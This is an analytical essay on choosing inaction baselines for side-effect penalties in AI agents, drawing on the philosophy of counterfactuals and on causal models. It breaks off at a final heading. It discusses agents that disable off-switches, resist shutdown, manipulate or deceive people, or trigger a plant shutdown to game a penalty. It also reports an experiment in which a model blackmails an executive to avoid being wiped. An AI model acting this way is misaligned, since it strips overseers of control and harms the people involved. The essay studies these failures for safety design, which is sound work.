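One of their examples concerns Hippolyte Fizeau, who measured the speed of light with a rotating toothed wheel. It seems natural to say that if he had recorded the same results with a slightly faster wheel, the speed of light would have been slightly higher. Evaluating this claim takes more than a small miracle, because the law would differ everywhere. Someone who can throw a ball at 40 miles an hour might also say that if she threw one from New York toward Los Angeles, it would take about 70 hours to arrive. She is ignoring gravity and air resistance for the whole trip.

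A more scientific example comes from Randall Munroe, who answers absurd questions with real physics. To work out what would happen if someone pitched a baseball at 90% of the speed of light, he supposes that the ball magically reaches that speed as it leaves the pitcher's hand. Normal physics applies from then on, and the resulting explosion flattens everything within about a mile. The laws of physics do allow a ball to reach this speed through an enormously unlikely coincidence among molecules, but nobody answering the question imagines that. So people at least sometimes prefer a small miracle, even when they could imagine the same event without breaking any laws.

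A defender of general rules could say that these claims are false, since the woman with the ball will withdraw hers when someone mentions gravity. Holguín and Teitel answer that people also withdraw claims that were true when they made them. If someone says "everyone is at the meeting" and a colleague objects that Barack Obama isn't, she can't just repeat herself, but what she said about her department was true.

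People in the debate could instead limit their rules to contexts in which someone is deciding what to do. Holguín and Teitel accept that this restriction would be interesting, but argue that both rules fail there too. Suppose Dorr's Frank expects to spend all his money on lottery tickets tomorrow, and cares most about having been right about the laws. If doing anything else would take a miracle, he should buy the tickets. Lavinia also expects to buy the tickets, but she thinks that actual history is the best possible and cares most about its being exactly as it was. If doing anything else would require a different past, she should buy them too. Neither piece of advice makes sense, so when people make decisions they sometimes hold the laws fixed and sometimes the past.

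Fizeau's case is a weak objection to Gallow, who is interested only in counterfactuals that hold fixed whatever the supposed event doesn't influence. Frank's and Lavinia's cases fit Gallow's theory well, because it advises neither of them to buy tickets. Someone who cared only about whether the laws and the past are both as they are would face Fizeau's combined bet and get no advice from the theory. Holguín and Teitel mention that Lavinia's case may also show that ordinary counterfactuals are only an approximate guide to rational choice.

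### When an intervention fits any model

Even if a causal model has a clear rule for interventions, someone has to decide which real-world actions count as interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that an obvious way of deciding makes the model impossible to refute. The paper uses causal Bayesian networks, which give each variable a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. An intervention replaces some of these distributions, much as it replaces equations in a structural causal model.

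In the opening dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities. $A$ has mean 0 and variance 1, while $B$ equals $A$ plus independent noise with the same mean and variance. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, so she predicts that if Omar sets $B$ to 5, $A$ will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal 5, but $A$ becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well, and asks him to try again. When he finally gets $B = 5$ with $A$ unchanged, she says this confirms her model.

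Someone who believes that $B$ causes $A$ could do the same. On that model, setting $B$ to 5 should give $A$ a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. If $A$ keeps its usual distribution, she can say that Omar must have interfered with $A$. Each counts an action as the right intervention only if it gives the result her model predicts, so no result could prove either of them wrong.

Under the general version of this rule, an action counts as an intervention on $B$ if it gives $B$ the intended distribution, leaves unchanged how every other variable depends on its causes, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its results match the model's prediction, so every model that fits the passive observations passes every test.

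They also prove that any rule with the following four features is circular in the same way:

- An action that has exactly the effects of one of the model's interventions counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we have listed.
- An action that creates new dependencies doesn't count as an intervention.

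The proof starts with an action that creates no new dependencies. Such an action has the same effects as some intervention in the model, perhaps a complicated one that changes every variable. If we add that intervention to the list, the action counts as that intervention, and it can count as another intervention only if the two have the same predicted effects. Since the list makes no difference to what an action counts as, this was already true before the addition.

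To make a test possible, we have to give up one of these features. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with cholesterol. Suppose that "bad" cholesterol (LDL) and "good" cholesterol (HDL) vary independently and equally, and that a score for heart disease is on average $2 \times \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$, with LDL and HDL measured from their averages. A researcher who measures only total cholesterol finds that each extra unit goes with an average increase of 0.5 in the score, and she concludes that total cholesterol causes heart disease at that rate. An experiment then raises LDL by 1, which raises total cholesterol by 1 but the score by 2.

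Under the circular rule, the experiment must have changed heart disease separately, so her model survives. But suppose she counts an action as an intervention on total cholesterol whenever it changes total cholesterol in the intended way, whatever else it does. Her model predicted 0.5 and the result was 2, so the experiment refutes it, whether or not she knows that total cholesterol has two parts.

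This rule can also be too strict. To find out how a week of smoking affects the heart, we might pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes. If some of them also started exercising to make up for it, they would still have taken up smoking, but their results shouldn't count against a correct model of what smoking does. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore consider counting only the simplest action that makes the intended change, which would exclude smoking with exercise. The measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model, and in one of their examples the same model passes with one measure and fails with another.

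Woodward's conditions can serve the same purpose if the experimenter checks them without using the result. She can confirm that a coin toss decided who would smoke, and that nobody changed their exercise routine, before she examines anyone's heart. If she decides afterward that a surprising result must have come from some other route, she is reasoning as Sofia did.

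## When the counterfactual should branch off from the actual run

Designers who agree on what counts as doing nothing still have to choose when the imagined inaction begins. The initial inaction baseline branches off at the start of the run, while the stepwise baseline branches off just before the latest action. Lewis faced a similar choice about when a miracle should occur, since a late miracle leaves an abrupt change and an early one gives the counterfactual history more time to diverge from the actual one. For a side-effect penalty, the branch point determines how long the agent continues to be penalized for something it has done.

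Krakovna described the resulting trade-off in the 2020 post she wrote as Vika. A late branch point stops the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, because by then the vase is safe in both the actual and counterfactual runs. For the same reason, it gives the agent no incentive to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions.

### The open door

In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. It can save the vase by closing the door, which takes one extra step.

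The stepwise baseline here includes inaction rollouts, which are meant to detect delayed damage. For simplicity, the penalty depends only on whether the vase is intact, and there is no discounting.

| Action | State it leads to | Stepwise penalty | Initial inaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Outside, door open, vase intact | 1 | 0 |
| Then walk on | At the store, vase broken | 0 | 1 |
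| Or close the door | Outside, door closed, vase intact | 0 (1 if gains count) | 0 |
| And then walk on | At the store, vase intact | 0 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout from the open door but not in the rollout from the closed house. The penalty applies even if the agent closes the door later, because the rollout has the agent do nothing more. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door takes time and doesn't reduce the penalty. If the penalty also counts gains, closing the door adds another 1, because the vase survives when it would otherwise have broken.

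The initial inaction baseline compares the agent with one that never left the house, in which case the vase is still whole. The agent is penalized only if the vase breaks, not for opening the door, so it closes the door.

### The red light

Vika's post adds an example in which a car starts at rest in state $s_0$. The agent gets a reward for reaching point B. When it accelerates, it enters $s_1$, where the car is moving toward a red light and a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent does nothing there, the car keeps its speed, hits the pedestrian ($s_2$) and continues to $s_3$. The agent could instead stop ($s_4$) and accelerate again ($s_5$). This time, suppose the penalty depends only on whether the pedestrian is unharmed.

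| Action | Transition | Stepwise penalty | Initial inaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | $s_0 \to s_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | $s_1 \to s_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Keep going | $s_2 \to s_3$ | 0 | 1 |
| Or stop at the light | $s_1 \to s_4$ | 0 (1 if gains count) | 0 |
| Accelerate again | $s_4 \to s_5$ | 0 | 0 |

The harmful action here is the no-op itself, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives this as a reason to use that baseline, but it also means the agent can hit the pedestrian at the red light without penalty.

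Changing the penalty weight $\beta$ doesn't help. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent never sets off, and at any lower value it runs the light, because stopping would delay its reward without reducing its penalty. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent stops as long as the penalty for a collision outweighs the reward lost to a short delay.

In both examples, the task requires the agent to set up the harm. If the agent could reach the store without opening the door, the single penalty for opening it might be enough to make the agent take the other way out.

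A starting-state baseline would get both examples right, since the vase and the pedestrian are unharmed at the start, but it brings back interference. In the comments on the post, adamShimi suggested comparing each possible next state with the current one. Hitting the pedestrian changes $s_1$ more than stopping does, so the agent would stop. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. If a running agent let people switch it off when it could have kept running, it would lose most of what it can achieve and receive a large penalty.

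### When the agent should undo its own work

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. Lindner and colleagues distinguish them by how the effect being undone relates to the task. The open door is a means of getting to the store and nobody needs it to stay open afterward, whereas the unbroken vase is a consequence of completing the task and the reason for giving the agent that task.

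They explain that agents undo such consequences because the reward leaves them out. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as lifting the vase off the belt. In all but simple tasks, the designer can't assign a reward to every consequence that made the task worth doing. The consequences left out earn no reward but are still penalized, so the agent can gain by reversing them.

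The stepwise baseline removes both kinds of offsetting, while the initial inaction baseline permits both. Lindner and colleagues therefore call for a new baseline and suggest using a causal graph. If the task is to reach a particular goal state, its consequences are whatever lies downstream of that state. The agent should not undo those consequences, but should be free to undo its other effects. It would then leave the vase safe and could still close the door it had opened on the way to the goal.

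This requires a causal graph of the agent and its environment, and a task with a definite goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks that give rewards throughout a run as an open problem. The rule would also protect bad consequences of reaching the goal. If a robot's goal is a full bath and the water then overflows, the flood is downstream of the goal, but the robot should still deal with it.

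Naiff and Goel instead consider an agent that commits to a policy for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. This is like an initial inaction baseline that resets each period. The agent has a reason to undo its changes within the period, and it overlooks harm that arrives later. They think this may be a good compromise because people usually want an agent to clean up after a short job, and because even unwanted offsetting may do little harm before people come to depend on a change.

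The period has to be long enough for the harm to appear and short enough that nobody has adapted to the change. For the door, a few minutes might be enough. But a buried pipe can leak for years before anyone notices, while a person may step onto a plank seconds after a robot lays it across a ditch. An agent that does both kinds of work would need different periods for different effects.

### Krakovna's remedies

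Krakovna prefers to keep the early branch point and reward every state where the task is still done, so that the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back on the belt. She argues that this is fair to ask of designers, because they have to describe what an agent should do anyway, while they can't list everything it should not do.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. Some tasks have no state in which they are complete. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. The states after completion can also have side effects, which the agent may ignore if the reward is high enough to prevent offsetting.

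The last objection applies when the agent can't maintain the result without doing damage. Suppose that at each step the vase is intact, the agent receives a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1. If it can keep the vase safe only by blocking a corridor, for a further penalty of 1.5 per step, it still gains 0.5 per step, so it blocks the corridor. If there were a harmless way to keep the vase safe, the penalty would still lead the agent to choose it.

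The concern about shutdown has some experimental support, even without a lasting reward. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in Turner and colleagues' off-switch gridworld, where the run ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it disables the switch. With the initial inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the measure counted only losses, but left it alone if the measure also counted gains.

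This makes the early branch point less attractive. Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses was the only measure to pass the sushi, vase and box tests with the initial inaction baseline, but the agent using it disabled the off-switch. With the version that also counts gains, the agent left the switch alone but put the vase back on the belt. A lasting reward for the intact vase might correct the offsetting, but it would also make staying switched on more valuable. Krakovna and colleagues caution that the result depends on how interruption works, and that it doesn't hold in another environment where the interrupted agent gets stuck and the run continues.

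When a lasting reward isn't feasible, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. The baseline is then what the world would be like if the agent had done nothing since its last task reward. Once the agent lifts the vase off the belt and collects its reward, the vase is safe in the new baseline, so the agent has nothing to offset. The agent on its way to the store receives no reward until it arrives. Its baseline still has a closed door and an intact vase, so it closes the door. The driver stops at the light for the same reason.

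This handles all three cases, but it assumes that rewards are rare and come only for completing the task. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. A bonus for getting out of the house would restart the baseline with the door already open, and the agent would again have no reason to close it. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would be the stepwise one. Krakovna adds that the penalty needs inaction rollouts whenever the baseline restarts and at the end of the run. Otherwise, a vase that was still falling when the reward arrived would break in the new baseline too, and the agent would never be penalized for it.

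There is also a technical problem with the initial inaction baseline. Standard reinforcement learning methods work most easily when the reward depends only on the current situation, a condition called the Markov property. The stepwise baseline needs only the previous state. The initial inaction baseline also needs the number of steps since the start, because it asks where an idle agent would be by now. Krakovna offers two ways around this:

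- Pick one state at random from a run in which the agent does nothing, and use it as the baseline.
- Calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a simulated run of the agent's policy with a simulated run of inaction.

A commenter pointed out that the single penalty depends on the agent's entire policy, and asked how that would make learning easier. Krakovna replied that designers could choose a random number of steps, simulate both policies for that many steps and compare the two end states. This requires a complete model of the environment, while picking one baseline state requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

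However, a randomly chosen state can again give the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose a run lasts 20 steps and a person eats her lunch at step 4. A state picked at random from steps 1 to 20 has a 15% chance of still containing the lunch. In those runs, the agent has the same reason to keep the lunch from her as under the starting-state baseline.

### Agents that restrict their own options

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. Stuart Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) argues that side-effect penalties can make an agent time-inconsistent. Its main example uses the stepwise baseline, and Armstrong then extends the argument to the inaction and initial state baselines.

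In the example, a robot gets a reward $r$ the first time it reaches a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary reward, $p$, for the first time it reaches a red button, which is seven steps away at the start. Moving from $n$ steps away to $m$ steps away costs the robot $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. A short route reaches the blue button in 8 steps but passes within three steps of the red one. A long route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button. Adding up the changes along each route gives

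$$\text{short: } r\gamma^8 - 2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7), \qquad \text{long: } r\gamma^{46} - 2p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30}).$$

Now suppose the robot can prevent itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, with $n$ above 30, and the only downside is the penalty. The red button lies to the south, so the robot would need $n + 3$ turns to reach it. It incurs a penalty of $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$ immediately. After that, it can take the short route without further penalty, because wherever it walks, it still has to wait before it can go south.

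With $\gamma = 0.9$, $r = 2$ and $p = 1$, the short route is worth 0.36 and the long route is worth less than staying put. The robot therefore blocks itself for 40 turns and then takes the short route, which is worth 0.39. It had no use for the red button and would not have gone south anyway. It limits its own options only because the penalty measures what it could have done.

Armstrong presents this as generally better than either route, but a block this long is worthwhile only with fairly heavy discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the 40-turn block incurs almost four times the short route's penalties. A 12-turn block would still be worthwhile. It covers the eight steps to the blue button and the four back toward the red one, and its penalties are slightly lower than the short route's for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

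The starting-state and initial inaction baselines always compare the actual robot with one that is seven steps from the red button. The actual robot's penalty is $p\,|\gamma^7 - \gamma^n|$ whenever it is $n$ steps away. It can reduce this penalty by making sure it could never get to the red button in fewer than seven turns, even as it walks past.

Armstrong's follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), traces the time inconsistency to the deviation measure. Attainable utility measures how well the agent could do if it chose its best available actions, so removing some of those actions changes the penalty. If the measure depended only on the actual and baseline states, and not on what the agent could do from them, the penalty would be an ordinary reward function. With the stepwise baseline, this reward would depend on the previous and current states, which is common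 in reinforcement learning. Branching off again at every step therefore does not cause the inconsistency, and moving the branch point would not remove it.

Armstrong admits that the distinction is partly a matter of description. A robot that can't go south could equally be described as being in a special state where choosing "south" has the same effect as some other action. Under that description, the robot's set of actions never changes, so the robot counts as time-consistent. But it still puts itself in that state to reduce its penalty.

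### How other people react

The branch point also affects whether the agent is penalized for what people do in response to it. While working on an earlier penalty called whitelisting, Turner described an agent as clingy if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. Suppose an agent moves a vase, and a person then decides to break it, which he could do only because the agent had moved it. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the vase would still be whole. The initial inaction baseline therefore penalizes the agent for the person's decision, which gives it a reason to limit what people can do.

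Turner's alternative compares the agent's plan with inaction one turn at a time, and is meant to count the agent's own effects and leave out other people's. The agent no longer gains by restricting people, but it can avoid the penalty by getting them to do the damage, through threats or more direct coercion. Turner saw this as a possibly fundamental trade-off. Penalizing the agent for everyone's reactions gives it an incentive to take away their freedom, but leaving those reactions out works only if nobody can be manipulated. He doubted that any rule could, without value judgments, distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which the person decides to break it.

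Krakovna liked the turn-by-turn comparison because it avoids penalizing the agent repeatedly for the same action. She suggested applying it to anything in the environment that reacts to the agent, not just people. She agreed that the incentive to manipulate people could be very bad, but wasn't sure that penalizing the agent for people's reactions would lead it to control them. Holding people in place would itself be a large effect, so the agent might instead avoid influencing them too much. She thought the trade-off could be between offsetting and manipulation, and that some combination of the two baselines might avoid it.

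Her doubt about control seems right. In the initial inaction baseline, people go about their lives, so an agent that froze them would end up far from the baseline. But the penalty is lowest when people behave as if the agent had never acted, and an agent could try to bring that about by hiding what it does. An early branch point therefore doesn't remove the incentive to deceive people. It can also penalize the agent for what people do after it has saved them. In Krakovna's example, an agent deflects an asteroid that would otherwise strike the Earth. Everything people do afterward is missing from the baseline, so the agent has a reason to offset the rescue.

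Turner's version also addresses the door and the red light. He noticed that a turn-by-turn comparison could penalize an agent for damage that never happens, such as when it pushes a vase off a table and catches it. He therefore counted a predicted effect only if it also occurs, at the same time, when the agent carries out its full plan. This rule would not penalize an agent for a broken vase if it opens the door and then closes it, because no vase breaks. It would penalize an agent once for leaving the door open. It would penalize the driver for accelerating only if the driver went on to hit the pedestrian, and an agent that put a rescued vase back on the belt would be penalized when the vase broke.

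To apply this rule, the agent has to know its whole plan in advance and predict what everyone else will do. Turner assumed that it could do both perfectly. Krakovna objected that an agent would not be penalized for effects too complicated for it to model, so it would have an incentive to achieve its goals through them. Turner agreed that modeling such effects was demanding, and said he had been looking for a solution that ignored practical limits.

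## Whether the abrupt change distorts the penalty

After choosing a branch point, designers must decide how the agent comes to do nothing there. The simplest way is to replace its action with a no-op. In the resulting counterfactual history, the agent is about to act and then, for no reason, doesn't. Philosophers object to this kind of abrupt change, or "bump", because it can make strange counterfactuals true. A bump matters for a side-effect penalty only if it changes the baseline state. The philosophers in this dispute don't discuss penalties, and researchers who design penalties say little about bumps, so several steps connecting the two debates are inferences rather than published results.

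### When the bump is harmless

In a Markov decision process, the transition function specifies what happens after a no-op even if the agent's policy would never choose one, and it doesn't depend on how the agent chose its action. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) makes this separation explicit by treating the agent's decision as one variable in a structural causal model. The policy is the equation for that variable, and its inputs are the agent's observations and a noise term independent of the other noise in the model. Substituting a no-op replaces only this equation, so it violates the agent's policy but no law of the modeled environment, and a vase on a conveyor belt still moves by the same rule.

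The bump is harmless if nothing downstream depends on the agent's earlier deliberation except through its action or the recorded state. Let $z$ be the recorded state at the branch point and $Y$ any later variable that the penalty uses. The condition is

$$P(Y \mid do(\text{no-op}), z) = P(Y \mid \text{no-op}, z).$$

The left side describes what follows if the designer forces the agent to do nothing. The right side describes what follows from the same recorded state if the agent chooses to do nothing. When the two are equal, stopping for no reason has the same consequences as deciding to stop.

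Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of this condition that separates the action an agent intends from the action it carries out. If no unmeasured factor influences both the agent's choice and what happens next, then knowing the intended action doesn't help us predict later states or rewards once we know the state and the action carried out. They study how an agent can earn more reward, not side effects. But a bump is a mismatch between the intended action and the one carried out, so we can also use their result to identify when a bump makes no difference.

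One of their examples shows how the condition can fail. A hidden factor influences both what the agent intends and whether it gets a reward. The agent's chance of a reward is 0.1 if it does what it intended and 0.9 if it does the opposite. Left to itself, the agent always does what it intended, so its records show a reward rate of 0.1 for every action. A designer who used those records to predict the result of forcing the agent to do the opposite of what it intended would expect a 0.1 chance of a reward, when the actual chance is 0.9.

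We can't detect this problem from records of ordinary behavior. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any decision process of the kind they study, there is another with the same observed transitions but different transitions under intervention. They propose an experiment for learning better policies that could also provide the missing evidence. The experimenter interrupts the agent just before it acts, notes what it intended to do, and picks its action at random. The agent may change its mind several times while deliberating, so only its final intention counts.

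A designer could test whether the abrupt change is harmful by comparing two groups of runs in which the agent takes a no-op from the same recorded state. In one group the agent had intended to act, and in the other it had intended to do nothing. If the same things happen afterward in both groups, the change is harmless in that state.

### When others can read the agent's plan

Agents built on language models often write out a plan before they act, and people or monitoring programs may read it. Suppose the plan is to open a valve at noon, but the designer's no-op leaves it shut. Anyone who compares the plan with the valve will notice the mismatch, and any response they make becomes part of the baseline.

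A program can detect the counterfactual without access to the agent's written plan. If it runs a copy of the agent on the same inputs, it will predict that the valve opens, and it can then observe that the valve stays shut. A rival program could exploit this by committing to wreck the plant whenever the agent fails to follow its own plan. The rival never has to do so in reality, because the real agent always follows its plan. But the baseline now contains a wrecked plant, so any damage the agent does looks small in comparison.

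The plan influences both the agent's action and other people's response. An agent that stops of its own accord has usually planned to stop, so the plan and the action match on the right side of the equation but not on the left.

The household robot that was off only during power cuts also violates the equation, but there the right side is misleading, because an idle robot is evidence of thawed food. For hidden factors like this, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends evaluating a policy with the transitions under intervention. That works for the power cut, but when the hidden factor is a plan that others can read, the intervention itself introduces the unwanted alarm. So a designer who finds that the two sides differ still has to work out which one to trust.

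Adding the plan to the recorded state doesn't solve this. If $z$ includes the plan to open the valve, both sides of the equation describe what happens when the valve stays shut despite the plan. The equation can then be true even though the baseline still contains the alarm. For the equation to show that the bump is harmless, $z$ has to leave out records of what the agent was about to do.

### A cooling loop with three baselines

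An invented example shows how much this can matter. An agent runs the cooling loop of an industrial plant. It posts each command to a log one minute before sending it, and a safety program checks that the commands match the log. The penalty is

$$10 \times \big|p_{\text{actual}} - p_{\text{baseline}}\big|,$$

where $p$ is the probability of an emergency shutdown in the next hour. If the agent runs the loop normally, $p_{\text{actual}}$ is 0. If it causes a shutdown, $p_{\text{actual}}$ is 1.

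The designer could imagine the agent's inaction in three ways. In the first, the agent posts a command but never sends it. The safety program treats this as a fault or a break-in and shuts the plant down with probability 0.9. In the second, the signal that starts the agent got lost this morning. The staff have seen this before and switch to a backup pump, which is inadequate one time in ten. In the third, the past was different in an ordinary way, so a human operator was on shift and ran the loop safely.

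| Baseline | Chance of shutdown in the baseline | Penalty for running normally | Penalty for causing a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden unexplained stop | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Lost start signal | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| Operator ran the loop | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 5 for running the plant normally and 0 for causing a shutdown. With the sudden stop as the baseline, subtracting the penalty leaves $5 - 9 = -4$ for running normally and $-1$ for causing a shutdown, so the agent shuts the plant down. The corresponding totals are 4 and $-9$ with the lost signal as the baseline, and 5 and $-10$ with the operator, so in both cases the agent keeps the plant running.

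Counting only increases in the probability of a shutdown would remove the penalty for running normally, but with the sudden stop, the penalty for causing a shutdown would still be only 1. The inaction rollouts that Krakovna and colleagues use give a similar result. They compare stopping now with acting once more and then stopping. The agent leaves a posted command unsent in both futures, so the chance of a shutdown is about 0.9 in each. The penalty is then almost zero for running normally and still only about 1 for causing a shutdown. Similarly, the driver can spill the coffee without penalty because the car is about to crash in the baseline.

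The mismatch separates the sudden stop from the lost signal. The lost signal and the operator differ in whether the baseline leaves the loop idle or has someone else run it. An abrupt change can't explain that difference, since both histories are unremarkable.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that is close to the operator baseline. The agent can hand any decision to a human, and the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision. For the cooling loop, a designer could similarly replace the agent's action with a handover to the operator, which doesn't require imagining a different past. An unexpected handover is still abrupt, but trained staff would know how to respond.

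### Whether it matters if the bump is a miracle

The philosophical dispute makes little difference in the cooling loop example. On Lewis's view, a small miracle in the processor stops the command. On Dorr's view, the past differs microscopically and the processor makes an error without breaking any law. Gallow's view requires neither a miracle nor a different past, and holds fixed whatever the stop doesn't influence, including the posted plan. If the counterfactual history departs from the actual one after the agent has posted its plan, the safety program finds the same mismatch on all three views, and the chance of a shutdown is 0.9.

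If the change comes a little earlier, the agent can decide to wait and post a plan that contains no command, so the safety program has nothing to flag. A miracle or a microscopic difference in the past could produce this history too. The penalty therefore depends on whether the change comes before or after someone can read the plan, not on whether it breaks a law of nature. This is an inference from the three accounts, which were not written with monitoring programs in mind.

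Lewis's ranking would tend to select the history with the alarm because it favors the latest small miracle, and a processor failure just before the command is later than a change of mind before the plan. Preferring lawful histories that match ours for as long as possible would have the same result. Backtracking that lets earlier causes vary more freely could instead select the operator's shift, depending on the weights the designer chooses.

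### Asking what would happen if the agent stopped now

A defender of the sudden stop can reply that 0.9 is the correct answer to "what if it stopped now?" The agent has already posted its plan, the safety program would notice, and the plant would probably shut down. Someone deciding whether to switch the agent off in the middle of a run needs this number. It also shows how much the plant depends on the agent to finish what it starts.

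This reply is right about the counterfactual, but it may answer the wrong question for a penalty. The designer wants to know how much the agent changes compared with an unremarkable alternative, and a plant with a baffling fault isn't unremarkable. The alarm occurs in the baseline only because the designer removed a command without removing the plan to send it.

A more complicated counterfactual could keep the sudden stop but leave out the alarm. Carey and colleagues describe a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which could change attendance and so affect students' test results. They show how to ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were the same as if it had gone online. The same method could describe a plant where the pump gets no command but the safety program behaves as if the command had arrived.

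Preventing the safety program from noticing the missing command requires a causal model that includes the program, and it adds a second abrupt change to the history. It could also remove reactions that the designer wants to keep. For example, if the program would have started the backup pump, preventing that reaction could make the plant overheat. Changing the plan along with the action avoids this problem.

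### Edited and resampled reasoning

Experiments on language models give some evidence of how much an abrupt change can matter. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of thought, the reasoning some models write out before they answer. In one scenario, the model plays an AI assistant at a fictional company that plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. Company emails reveal that the executive in charge is having an affair, and in some runs the model blackmails him to prevent the wipe.

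The researchers tried to change the model's course by inserting a sentence into its reasoning. The sentence could express doubt, raise an ethical concern, consider the consequences, suggest an alternative, question the plan or call for a pause. They compared two methods:

- *Editing*: they inserted a sentence that they had written themselves, or took one from another model's reasoning or from a different run of the same model.
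- *Resampling*: they had the model continue its own reasoning many times from the chosen point, and picked a continuation with the intended meaning.

They first made the changes at the five most influential positions in each chain. Edited sentences mostly had effects close to zero on the rates of blackmail and, in a related scenario, whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, including reductions of up to 100% for some targets. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

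The researchers also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect on the reasoning within that span, and includes a separate test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
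| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones. The difference in how often it changed its plan right away was smaller. In the blackmail scenario, it did so after 67.4% of resampled sentences and 64.7% of handwritten ones, and most of the drop in ignored sentences came from cases where the model acknowledged the new sentence but kept its plan.

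For mathematics, the pattern reversed, and the model ignored resampled sentences more than three times as often as handwritten ones. Resampled sentences still had a slightly larger average local effect, at 3.84 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction may depend less on its context than a change to a strategic plan does.

These results don't show that insertion has an effect of its own. A language model with fixed settings samples its next word from probabilities that depend only on the text so far. An inserted sentence therefore has the same effect as it would if the model had written it at that point, so the condition for a harmless bump holds if $z$ is all the preceding text. The difference between editing and resampling must come from which sentences the researchers used and where they used them. A sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings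 remains in the text, just as a posted plan remains in the log after the designer removes the command.

Resampling may also have had an advantage unrelated to smoothness. It can produce a sentence of doubt only where the model has some chance of writing one, so it may have worked more often on chains that were already more likely to change course. To make inserted sentences more probable, Macar and colleagues used an AI agent that could see the model's word probabilities as it wrote them. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones.

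*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the edits failed because the models noticed them. The researchers altered half of the chains they gave to four open models and asked each model whether anyone had changed its reasoning. When warned that this was possible, the models generally did only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so. This was true on many of the tests even when the second half of the reasoning had been deleted. Without the warning, the models performed at chance.

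The models did better at locating a change when the researchers told them that one irrelevant step had been inserted. On one set of questions, they found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, depending on the model. They almost never found a deleted or paraphrased step. The models and tasks differed from those in *Thought Branches*, and Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading proprietary models because outsiders can't supply the start of those models' reasoning. Still, a model could ignore an awkward sentence without recognizing it as an edit.

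The analogy with side-effect penalties is limited. Macar and colleagues changed sentences, not actions, and did not calculate a penalty. Their abrupt changes usually had too little effect on the final decision, whereas the abrupt stop in the cooling loop has too much effect on the plant. The safety program's task is also easier than that of the models Napa and colleagues tested, because it only has to compare a log with a list of commands. The experiments support the narrower point that the way a change is introduced can alter its measured effect, and that the size and direction of this difference depend on the task.

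### Resampling the decision to do nothing

Resampling also suggests a way to build a baseline for agents that run on language models, since their outputs are usually partly random. To get a baseline in which the agent's plan matches its inaction, a designer could go back to a moment before the agent wrote its plan and rerun its reasoning from the same inputs until it decides to do nothing.

The random choice of words is the noise term in Carey and colleagues' description of a policy. If this noise is independent of everything else in the environment, it can serve the same purpose as the unstable gas that decides whether an AI turns on. A different random draw leads the agent to do nothing, while its inputs stay the same. If a deterministic program generates the draws, the designer only has to change its seed.

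If the agent decides to wait in one run out of a hundred, the designer needs a hundred attempts on average to get a run where it waits, and if it never waits, the method fails. Deleting the plan and letting the agent continue isn't a reliable shortcut. Macar and colleagues found that models often restate a deleted idea later, and that important planning statements are particularly hard to remove.

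The designer also has to check what the agent does when it skips a command. It might send its supervisor an alarming message, and then the run would no longer be a no-op. Rejecting those runs leaves only the ones where the agent waits quietly.

### Which construction suits each baseline

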